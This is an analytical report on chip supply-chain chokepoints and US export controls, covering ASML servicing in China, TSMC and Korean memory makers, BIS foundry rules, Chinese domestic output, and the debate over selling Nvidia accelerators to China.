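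ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, down from 33 per cent in 2025. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) attributes the drop partly to American restrictions. ASML had also been working through a backlog of Chinese orders, as the headline suggests. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC already have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a new sales ban would have little effect on them until those machines were in use.

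Published counts of ASML machines in China differ because they cover different machines. ASML's head of China, Shen Bo, gave the largest count, about 1,400, in November 2023. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) shows that this includes machines that only take measurements. It also includes many older lithography models, and Liang and Hsiao note in *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China* that most of the machines may have no role in advanced chipmaking.

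IO+ says that more than 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese factories, and AI Futures Project says that China imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024. Both figures appear to count only immersion machines. ASML sells about 130 of those a year, so China's 70 per cent share in 2024 came to about 90. The figures are far too low to include dry DUV machines, because China received roughly 240 ASML lithography machines of all kinds in 2024 alone, 59 per cent of the about 400 sold. So China probably has a little over 300 machines suited to advanced multipatterning, out of well over 1,400 ASML machines in total.

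### How long the machines would run without ASML

ASML's support engineers recalibrate machines, diagnose faults, replace worn parts and install software updates. About 10,000 of them work in customers' factories around the world, and each trains for nearly a year before working unsupervised. Some of their skill is hard to write down. Gilli and colleagues describe an engineer who felt a slight warp in a cooling hose and prevented a burst that would have stopped the machine.

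The United States has tried to cut off this support. Lim's *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (2024) reported American pressure on the Dutch government in April 2024. Van Gerven's *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (2024) reported that in August the Dutch were planning to let licences for servicing ASML's best DUV machines lapse at the end of the year. But ASML was still servicing machines in China in late 2026. The MATCH Act, the bill before Congress, would stop this. Dutch licences cover goods such as spare parts, so they do not directly prevent engineers from giving advice or making adjustments.

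IO+ says that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would face falling yields within 12 to 18 months, but it gives no source or method for the estimate. The best public support comes from Lithos Graphien, an anonymous industry veteran, who wrote in *Lithography* in 2024 that immersion machines can often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a spare part. Graphien expected machines that lost their supply of parts at the end of 2024 to keep working "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond". That fits a delay of a year or more, but it is one person's judgement and concerns the loss of parts rather than of all support.

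Experience with American equipment suggests that factories can keep running longer without full support. The United States has limited support since October 2022, but SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips in 2023 and still does. This is weak evidence, because BIS granted some licences and ASML kept servicing its machines, but losing much of the American support did not quickly shut the factories down.

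Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chipmakers already use outside engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. With more than 300 immersion machines, they could strip some for parts and reserve the best-working ones for the most difficult layers. Output of advanced chips would probably fall first, because a machine with worsening overlay can still print simpler patterns. The 12-to-18-month figure is therefore a plausible guess at when advanced output would start to fall, but a poor estimate of when it would end altogether.

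Servicing gives the Dutch and American governments leverage and information as long as they do not cut it off. Graphien says that ASML can account for every machine and that no Chinese company could run one in secret. A ban would end both advantages. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says it would also cost the company 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue, or almost €5 billion on 2025 figures. ASML's service income from China is usually estimated at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so his figure must include lost machine sales.

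### China's own machines

In 2015, Chinese planners aimed to produce immersion DUV machines domestically by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. They missed the first target, but only narrowly if one working machine is enough to meet it. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had begun making immersion machines by July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. It planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked start-up, and from SMEE, China's older lithography company.

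Gilli and colleagues think the machines are still in development, although news reports described them as being in mass production. Five machines is less than 4 per cent of what ASML ships in a year, and the first customers will use them to test production lines. Nobody has published the machines' speed or overlay. Many of the critical parts come from Japan, where delays have limited output, so a Japanese export control could stop the project.

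The EUV effort is much further behind. Engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025 with parts from old ASML machines and help from former ASML employees. By August 2026 it could generate EUV light but had not exposed a wafer, and in September TrendForce (2026) reported that it had not produced a working chip. One Chinese research group has a light source of about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. The government wants chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

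In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied this, and nobody has published evidence that it happened. A smuggled machine would help Chinese engineers copy components, but it would not give them the suppliers or experience needed to make many reliable machines.

AI Futures Project forecasts China's progress by matching its machines to earlier ones from ASML. It judges that China's best DUV machine in 2025 resembled ASML's from 2007. ASML then took 8 years to produce a machine that could make 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC took 3 more to make such chips commercially. At the same pace, China would have the machine in 2033 and make the chips commercially in 2036. China's EUV prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC made 5-nanometre chips with EUV.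 At that pace, China would do the same between 2037 and 2039.

This method relies on the history of one company. China can skip ASML's dead ends, spend more public money and use AI to write software and run simulations, none of which the baseline includes. According to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, the bank UBS expects Chinese immersion DUV machines in high-volume manufacturing within two to five years, but no viable EUV machine within a decade. UBS's DUV forecast is much earlier than the baseline's, partly because it does not require the machines to make 7-nanometre chips at scale. Under both forecasts, China would have no commercial EUV machines until well into the 2030s.

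### Do bans speed up Chinese toolmakers?

ASML's Dassen told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would accelerate China's development of competing machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, accepts limits on the most advanced machines but wants to keep selling older ones to China. He argues that isolating China would push it to invest more, and that continued sales let the West follow and influence its progress (Hardwareluxx, *China-Exporte*). ASML earns billions from these sales, so its argument needs independent support.

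There is good evidence that controls changed what Chinese chipmakers buy. They used to avoid domestic lithography machines, and one Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". In 2025, SMIC was testing one. Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market rose from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023, according to the House committee, and Tom's Hardware puts it at 35 per cent in 2025. The two sources may measure the market differently, but the share has clearly risen. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, up from 6 billion in all of 2020.

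China's ambition to make its own chipmaking machines predates the controls. By 2015, it had set targets for DUV and EUV machines and started its main chip investment fund. The fund's first two rounds raised about $52 billion by 2019, and the third, focused on equipment, added $48 billion. Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. The House committee argues that Chinese toolmakers may already have more state money than they can use. If so, any extra government spending prompted by a ban would help them little.

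Selling machines to China can also build up rivals. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares toolmakers with Tesla, which buys more than 95 per cent of the parts for its Shanghai factory locally. Tesla helped develop suppliers that now serve its Chinese competitors. Chinese engineers can also learn by taking apart the DUV machines they already own, with or without a ban.

ASML's claim is most convincing for a complete cutoff. A new lithography machine improves through use in a busy factory, where its makers can find and fix faults. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to run domestic machines in production while ASML's are available and better. Schilling, in *Lithografie im Chipkrieg*, adds that a servicing ban could teach Chinese engineers more about the machines by forcing them to do the maintenance themselves. But the ban would also leave Chinese factories with fewer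 good machines and fewer working chips. China would probably have a usable DUV machine of its own sooner, but no published study has measured whether that effect would be larger than the loss of advanced chips in the meantime.

### Keeping the chain narrow for future agreements

Some researchers want to control chipmaking machines to make limits on AI training easier to verify, a reason unrelated to keeping China behind. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may one day need to limit the training of the most dangerous AI systems, and that no major power will accept a limit unless it can check that its rivals are complying. Checking would mean keeping track of AI chips, including new ones as they leave the factory. Today inspectors would need to watch only a few factories. Each additional country with the equipment to make such chips would mean more sites to inspect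 and another government that could refuse.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with extinction risk from AI. He thinks the concentration of the supply chain is worth protecting. At a minimum, he says, governments should let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to accept future inspections. He expects this to be much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

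China's consent to inspections matters most, but China is also the main target of the controls. If Chinese chipmakers switch to domestic machines, inspectors will no longer be able to draw on ASML's knowledge of where the machines are and how they run. The world would then have two supply chains, one of them largely invisible to the United States and its allies. Years of controls meant to weaken China could also make its government less willing to admit inspectors. Barnett calls diplomacy between the United States and China a priority.

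A Chinese supply chain might still be manageable if Beijing agreed, because a few large state-backed companies would probably run it and an advanced chip factory is hard to hide. Forecasts for EUV suggest that the most advanced part of the present chain will also stay narrow for about a decade. But chips are useful to inspectors only while dangerous systems need many of them. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even a factor of 3 each year would reduce the requirement about 59,000-fold over ten years.

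A narrow supply chain is most useful to inspectors in the next few years, while China still depends on ASML. This is a good reason to keep the machines from spreading to countries that make no advanced chips, but a much weaker reason to end servicing in China, because ASML's engineers are among the few outsiders who can see what the machines there are doing.

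## Chip fabrication, memory and packaging in Taiwan and South Korea

ASML has shipped most of its EUV machines to Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC uses them to make the processors in nearly all leading accelerators, and SK hynix and Samsung use them to make the memory chips in HBM. American rules limit what all three companies can sell to Chinese buyers. Since November 2026, these rules have also blocked most of the remaining ways for Chinese designers to have AI processors made at TSMC. China's accelerator output now depends mainly on SMIC, which makes processors, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which has only just begun to make advanced HBM.

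### Why fabrication gathered at TSMC

When Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, most chip companies manufactured their own designs in-house. TSMC sold no chips of its own, so its customers did not have to show their plans to a competitor. Samsung and Intel do sell their own chips, which still puts them at a disadvantage as contract manufacturers.

A leading-edge plant costs more than $20 billion, and its machines lose most of their value within about five years, even if idle. TSMC keeps its plants full by pooling orders from Apple, Nvidia, AMD and many others. Its former rival GlobalFoundries gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018 because it could not justify the cost.

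Experience matters especially for AI chips because they are large. A common estimate of yield, the share of chips that work, is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose one factory has 0.2 defects per square centimetre and another has 0.1. For a phone processor of 1 square centimetre, the yields are 82 and 90 per cent. For a chip the size of Nvidia's H100 (8.14 square centimetres), they are 20 and 44 per cent, although designers can save some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts. Engineers find defects by studying finished wafers, so the company with the most orders tends to improve fastest. TSMC has usually started each new process with phone processors, which give it millions of small chips to learn from before it makes large ones.

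By mid-2025 TSMC had about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, according to TrendForce, and a much larger share for the most advanced chips.

### Why three firms make HBM

HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. More than a dozen companies made DRAM in the 1990s, but repeated price collapses ruined most of them, including Qimonda of Germany in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron survived with enough money and experience to develop HBM.

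In *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, Zakaria (2025) divides making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into three parts: the memory chips, the base chip that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that joins them. Manufacturers have to thin the memory chips, run thousands of vertical connections through them and stack 8 or 12 of them without the stack overheating. If each of 12 layers is added successfully 98 per cent of the time, only 78 per cent of the stacks work.

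SK hynix earned 50 per cent of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 3,900 by firm and 7,200 by country. Demand far exceeds supply. SK hynix's operating margin reached almost 80 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

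### Why packaging became a bottleneck

In TSMC's CoWoS process, the processor and the HBM sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. TSMC had offered CoWoS for about a decade before the AI boom, but few customers needed it, so TSMC had little spare capacity when orders surged in 2023. Analysts estimate that it could package about 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and about 75,000 a month at the end of 2025.

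Packaging scores much higher than HBM on Akimitsu's index, but it is probably an easier market to enter. A packaging line costs far less than a chip factory and takes less time to build. Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor already do some of the work, and Intel sells a competing process. Customers stay with TSMC partly because it is simpler to have one company make the processor, package it and take responsibility for defects.

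### The duty to check who designed a chip

In October 2024, TSMC told the US government that one of its chips had turned up in a Huawei accelerator. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, according to Reuters' *U.S. Ordered TSMC to Halt Shipments to China* (2024). CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million such processors, and SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million. In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nanometres or smaller to Chinese customers.

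A contract chipmaker cannot easily tell what a design will do. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), some contracts forbid it to analyse the design files, and a customer can have another company combine several less powerful chips into a powerful one. BIS had told manufacturers to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold.

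The foundry due diligence rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, therefore reversed the burden of proof. Chipmakers and packagers must presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a controlled data-centre chip. The rule originally offered three ways to overcome this presumption:

- BIS had approved the designer, or the designer met the criteria for "authorized" status.
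- The chipmaker packaged the chip itself, outside China, and attested that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager approved by BIS gave the same attestation.

A manufacturer can check the process and the transistor count without relying on the customer's word. For comparison, the H100 has 80 billion transistors.

BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether the foundry rule still applied to designers outside China. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China urged BIS to confirm that it did, arguing that Huawei had obtained unpackaged chips through such designers.

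The November 2026 rule made the check much stricter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a narrowing, meaning that there are fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Transistor-count attestations no longer help designers that are based, or have a parent company, in China, much of the Middle East and Central Asia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chipmakers also need a licence to send an advanced data-centre chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that only designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries can be authorized, which excludes Israeli firms. Designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, and BIS may treat applicants as authorized for 180 days after that.

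TSMC responded by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. TSMC's guidance still generally allows 28- and 40-nanometre chips if they do not use HBM or advanced packaging. Samsung also suspended some shipments. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect, so the 2024 order had not completely cut off access to it.

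The burden falls on many companies that have nothing to do with AI. Chipmakers have used 16-nanometre processes for about ten years to make parts for phones, televisions and cars. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* describes a Nikkei report that TSMC had also paused some orders from non-Chinese designers. BIS has accepted these delays to make it harder for customers to lie about their chips.

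### The HBM control and the Korean plants in China

American controls on AI hardware had concentrated on processors until December 2024, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes. That month BIS added HBM. The control covers memory stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, delivers roughly 7, and every kind of HBM in production at the time exceeded the limit. Because the foreign direct product rule applies, a South Korean company needs an American licence to send HBM from South Korea to China. Stacks built into an accelerator fall under the accelerator's rules instead, so every H20 sold legally in China has included HBM. Chinese companies also buy HBM through unofficial channels, where Reuters' sources say it can cost several times the normal price.

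The US also controls what South Korean companies can do in their Chinese factories. Samsung makes NAND, the memory used for storage, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. Washington had waived its equipment controls for these plants, but in August 2025 it revoked the waivers, effective at the end of the year. The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported that annual licences would replace them. The Commerce Department said it would license equipment to keep the factories running but not to expand or upgrade them, according to Outlook Business. TSMC also lost its waiver for a plant in Nanjing, which has only about 3 per cent of the company's capacity, according to TechRepublic's *US Tightens Chip Controls, Revokes TSMC's China Export Privileges* (2025).

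The companies must now negotiate every year for permission to maintain plants that cost them billions of dollars. SK hynix's 2027 licence for Dalian was still under discussion in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm also wants American equipment to expand the plant, and says it needs the income to help finance a $45 billion investment in New York. Solidigm has met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, still opposes expansion, though his department has not formally refused.

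In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) argues that Washington is heavily burdening the companies whose investment it wants. The annual licences make long-term planning harder. But SK hynix's operating profit in the third quarter alone was about $62 billion, more than the initial investment in New York. The group could probably pay for that investment without a larger plant in China.

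### SMIC's wafers and Huawei's accelerators

SMIC is the only Chinese company that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put China's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, apparently per month, in February. Chinese chipmakers planned to reach 100,000 within one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. Some reports put current output at 50,000 to 60,000, but that includes all chips at 22 nanometres and below.

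SMIC does not publish its yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 per cent of the processors for Huawei's latest accelerator worked, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) says that SMIC still gets substantially fewer good chips per wafer than TSMC, but gives no figure.

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Financial Times reported a plan to make 400,000. SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000, based on the processors and memory available to Huawei, including old stocks. Tom's Hardware reports a 2026 target of about 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, Huawei's main new model.

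| Source | Year | Accelerators | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | At most 200,000 | US government assessment of production capacity |
| Financial Times | 2025 | 400,000 | Huawei's reported plan |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | About 800,000 | Supply of processors and memory, including stocks |
| Tom's Hardware | 2026 | About 750,000 | Reported target for one model |

Part of the disagreement is probably about stockpiled processors. Huawei's older 910B accelerator has one main processor and the 910C has two, so the 2.9 million processors that SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC made would be enough for more than a million accelerators without any from SMIC. An estimate of what Chinese factories can make should therefore be much lower than an estimate of what Huawei can ship. The 2026 figure is a target, but it fits the company's expected revenue of $12 billion from AI chips, or at most $16,000 for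 each 950PR.

Making 750,000 accelerators with two processors each would take roughly 47,000 of SMIC's wafers, a fifth of a year's output at 20,000 a month. This assumes that a wafer has room for about 80 processors the size of the 910B's and that 40 per cent of them work, enough for 16 accelerators. At a yield of 20 per cent, it would take two fifths of the year's output. SMIC could supply that many wafers, but Huawei also needs some for its phones. Fifteen companies are competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

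### CXMT's memory

China's CXMT has become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 9 per cent of the market by revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The National Academy of Engineering of Korea thinks South Korea's lead over China has shrunk to two or three years in DRAM but is still four or five in HBM. CXMT makes its memory without EUV, and a Korean newspaper estimates that the extra DUV exposures this requires raise its lithography costs by almost half.

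Reports differ on how far CXMT has got with HBM3E, the generation before the newest. In October, Reuters' sources said that 20 to 30 per cent of its output met specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix, and that the chips performed more like the older HBM3. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), published in late November, reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. But Morgan Stanley reported that CXMT had begun mass production that month with a yield of about 40 per cent, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026). These accounts may differ mainly in what they count as mass production. Huawei sells accelerators with its own brand of HBM but has not disclosed who makes it.

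Accelerators can need more wafers for HBM than for processors. If an accelerator has eight stacks of eight memory chips, a wafer holds about 500 of those chips, and 40 per cent of the stacks work, then a wafer provides memory for about three accelerators, compared with processors for 16 in the calculation for SMIC. Making the memory for 750,000 accelerators in a year would take about 20,000 wafers a month.

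That is only about 6 per cent of the monthly capacity of 350,000 wafers that Nomura, a Japanese bank, expects CXMT to have by the end of 2026. CXMT's difficulty is therefore turning wafers into working stacks. Its Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM, designed for about 50,000 wafers a month, has been delayed from mid-2026 towards the end of the year. On the same assumptions, the plant could eventually supply memory for almost 1.9 million accelerators a year. To fill it, CXMT would have to make less ordinary memory, which is very profitable. CXMT's net profit in the third quarter was 54.4 billion yuan on revenue of 118.7 billion.

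### Which component limits China's output

HBM was probably the tightest limit in 2026. CXMT went ahead with production even though it would have to discard or rework most of its output, which makes sense only if its customers were desperate. Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers raised their accelerator prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose.

Nomura names leading-edge wafers and memory as the two limits on China's AI hardware. Processors may become the main limit if CXMT's memory yields keep improving. Huawei has used stocks of TSMC-made processors that it cannot replace, and the November rule pushes other Chinese designers to SMIC as well. Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

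After the rule came out, Morgan Stanley cut its forecast for Chinese accelerator shipments in 2027 only slightly, from 4.8 million to 4.6 million. Either few Chinese accelerators still depended on TSMC, or the bank expects SMIC to replace most of the lost supply. The forecast is six times the number of accelerators Huawei planned to make in 2026, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the forecast covers all Chinese designers and includes many less powerful chips.

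### How much leverage Taipei and Seoul have

Taiwan and South Korea easily meet Fishman's first two conditions for a chokepoint, because they dominate their markets and buyers have no quick substitute. They do much worse on the third. Chips are the largest export of both economies, so cutting off sales would hurt them severely. Their factories also need American equipment and software, and both governments rely on the United States for protection against a stronger neighbour. Taiwan buys most of its imported weapons from the United States, which also stations about 28,500 troops in South Korea.

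Taiwan has used its own controls cautiously. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of buyers that exporters need a licence to supply, which matched American policy. That September it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office under Chinese pressure. It suspended the limits within days to allow talks. It has never threatened to withhold chips from the United States.

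The December 2024 equipment rule exempts Japan and the Netherlands but not Taiwan or South Korea, which indicates how the US ranks its partners. South Korea also has to consider China, which hosts South Korean factories and buys many of their chips. After the dispute over the New York plants became public, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

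Taiwan and South Korea can still refuse some American demands. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed in September 2025 that half of the chips America needs from Taiwan be made in the United States, Taiwan's vice-premier rejected the idea. Taiwan also requires TSMC to keep its newest processes at home. This resistance slows the move of chip production to the United States but has not stopped it.

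### Plants in America

The US government has used subsidies and the threat of tariffs to attract chip factories. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided more than $50 billion for the industry, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on chips from companies that were not building in the United States. By then, TSMC had promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona.

Under a trade agreement announced in January 2026, the United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent, and Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States. Chipmakers building plants there may also import chips free of chip tariffs, up to a limit proportional to the capacity they are building. In 2025, South Korea had promised to invest $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding, in return for lower tariffs and chip terms no worse than Taiwan's. Samsung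 is building a processor plant in Texas, and SK hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028.

Only a small share of leading-edge production has moved so far. TSMC planned its first Arizona plant for about 20,000 wafers a month. Analysts' estimates suggest that its total capacity for chips of 5 nanometres and smaller was about 300,000 wafers a month in 2025, which would give the plant about 7 per cent. TSMC expects Arizona to have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips once all the planned factories are finished. The first Blackwell wafers made in Arizona in 2025 still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so the plant could not have supplied finished accelerators on its own.

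### Do chokepoints deter war?

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield", because a war would do so much harm to both China and the United States. In *The Chain of Peace*, an essay on War on the Rocks, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that the protection comes from the whole supply chain rather than from TSMC alone. They report finding that trade still deters military conflict, but that what states trade matters more than how much. In their account, goods deter war when they come from chokepoints that have no substitute. The essay doesn't give the data or statistical method behind this finding, so readers can't judge how strong the effect is.

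The argument is that China could not simply capture TSMC's factories and run them, because the foreign suppliers they depend on would stop deliveries. Japan, by contrast, could seize oil fields in Southeast Asia during the Second World War and use the oil. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the factories' EUV machines remotely. Pham and Scholten compare this arrangement to the *testudo*, a Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

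Pham and Scholten also think American policy is weakening the deterrent against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Export controls give China a reason to replace foreign suppliers, and once it has replaced them, it would lose less by invading. Moving factories to America reduces what the United States would lose in a war, and perhaps its willingness to defend Taiwan. They therefore recommend narrow controls with clear conditions for removing them. They support a TSMC plant in Arizona as insurance, but oppose trying to rebuild the entire chain in the United States.

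This convincingly explains why China could not profit from capturing TSMC. It is much weaker evidence about whether China would invade, because China's claim to Taiwan is political and much older than the chip industry. A government that wanted the island for other reasons might accept the loss of the factories.

Relocation is likely to weaken the American interest in Taiwan only slowly, since even TSMC's full plan leaves most of its newest capacity there. The November rule has already cut Chinese companies off from most of the AI processors they could lose in a war, though China still buys many other chips from Taiwan. American AI companies still depend on TSMC, so destroying its factories would set them back much further than their Chinese rivals.

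## Withholding AI accelerators from China or selling them

SMIC and CXMT can supply parts for only a limited number of accelerators, so Chinese AI companies want to buy many more from Nvidia. The United States began in 2022 with a strategy of denial, withholding every chip that would help much in training or running advanced AI. In 2025 it moved towards managed sale, which lets Nvidia and AMD sell China chips a generation or two behind the best, with conditions. Since then the Chinese government has blocked or discouraged most purchases, and in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping licensed data-centre chips to China.

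### The case for denial

Supporters of withholding accelerators believe that computing power limits progress in AI. A developer with more accelerators can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. China has many skilled researchers and plenty of electricity, so chips are what its developers lack most. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese factories cannot make up the shortage soon without better machines, so each accelerator the United States withholds leaves China with less computing power.

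In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. It had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies. By the new standard, even an old American chip is worth withholding if it is better than what China can make.

Chips are also scarce in the United States. A critic quoted in Abdullahi's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* argued that any deal to sell China more chips means "fewer Nvidia chips for U.S. firms". If so, each sale narrows the American lead both by adding to China's supply and by reducing the supply for American companies. Supporters of withholding chips also expect the Chinese government to back Huawei whatever the United States does. In that case, selling chips would keep Chinese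 AI companies competitive while Huawei catches up.

### The case for managed sale

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of selling AI accelerators to China. Silicon UK's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Hits Out At US Chip Export Controls* (2025) reports that in May 2025 he called the export controls "a failure" because they had given Chinese chip companies the energy and government support to develop faster.

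A Chinese AI company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei. Its payments help fund Huawei's next chip, its engineers find faults in the current one, and its programmers write software that other Huawei customers can use. Eventually Huawei may compete with Nvidia worldwide. Selling China a weaker Nvidia chip could prevent this while keeping the better ones for American companies. The revenue would pay for American research, and China's continued reliance on the chips would give the United States the kind of influence Hirschman described.

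Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security said in a January 2026 bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to fund its research has become weak, because the company can easily afford that research without them. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval* estimated in May 2026 that a working export scheme would bring Nvidia $3.5 billion to $4 billion a year. Nvidia (2026) reported net income of $59.7 billion and research spending of $7.1 billion for the three months to July 2026.

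### Chips designed to fit the rules

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and BIS issued a general rule in October. A chip fell under that rule only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. The A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the transfer rate to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then made a similar version of the H100, the H800.

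These chips did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. Slow links between chips are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model, but programmers can partly work around this. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and adding one for performance density. Nvidia responded with the H20. When the US government required a licence for that chip too, in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold chips and orders to suppliers.

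The Trump administration changed its mind in July 2025, after Huang lobbied for sales, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said at the end of August that the government had still not published a regulation on the payment (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

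By then Chinese officials did not want companies to buy the chips. After American lawmakers proposed compulsory security features for exported chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied. Officials told companies to stop buying it, and Nvidia halted production with about 700,000 chips for China left idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. In September officials ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip designed for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

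That month China's competition authorities also made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them degraded chips. Nvidia had degraded the chips to comply with American law, so it was hard for the company to satisfy both governments.

### The terms of the January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the sales. Nvidia had not weakened this chip for China. The BIS rule that followed in January also covers AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips.

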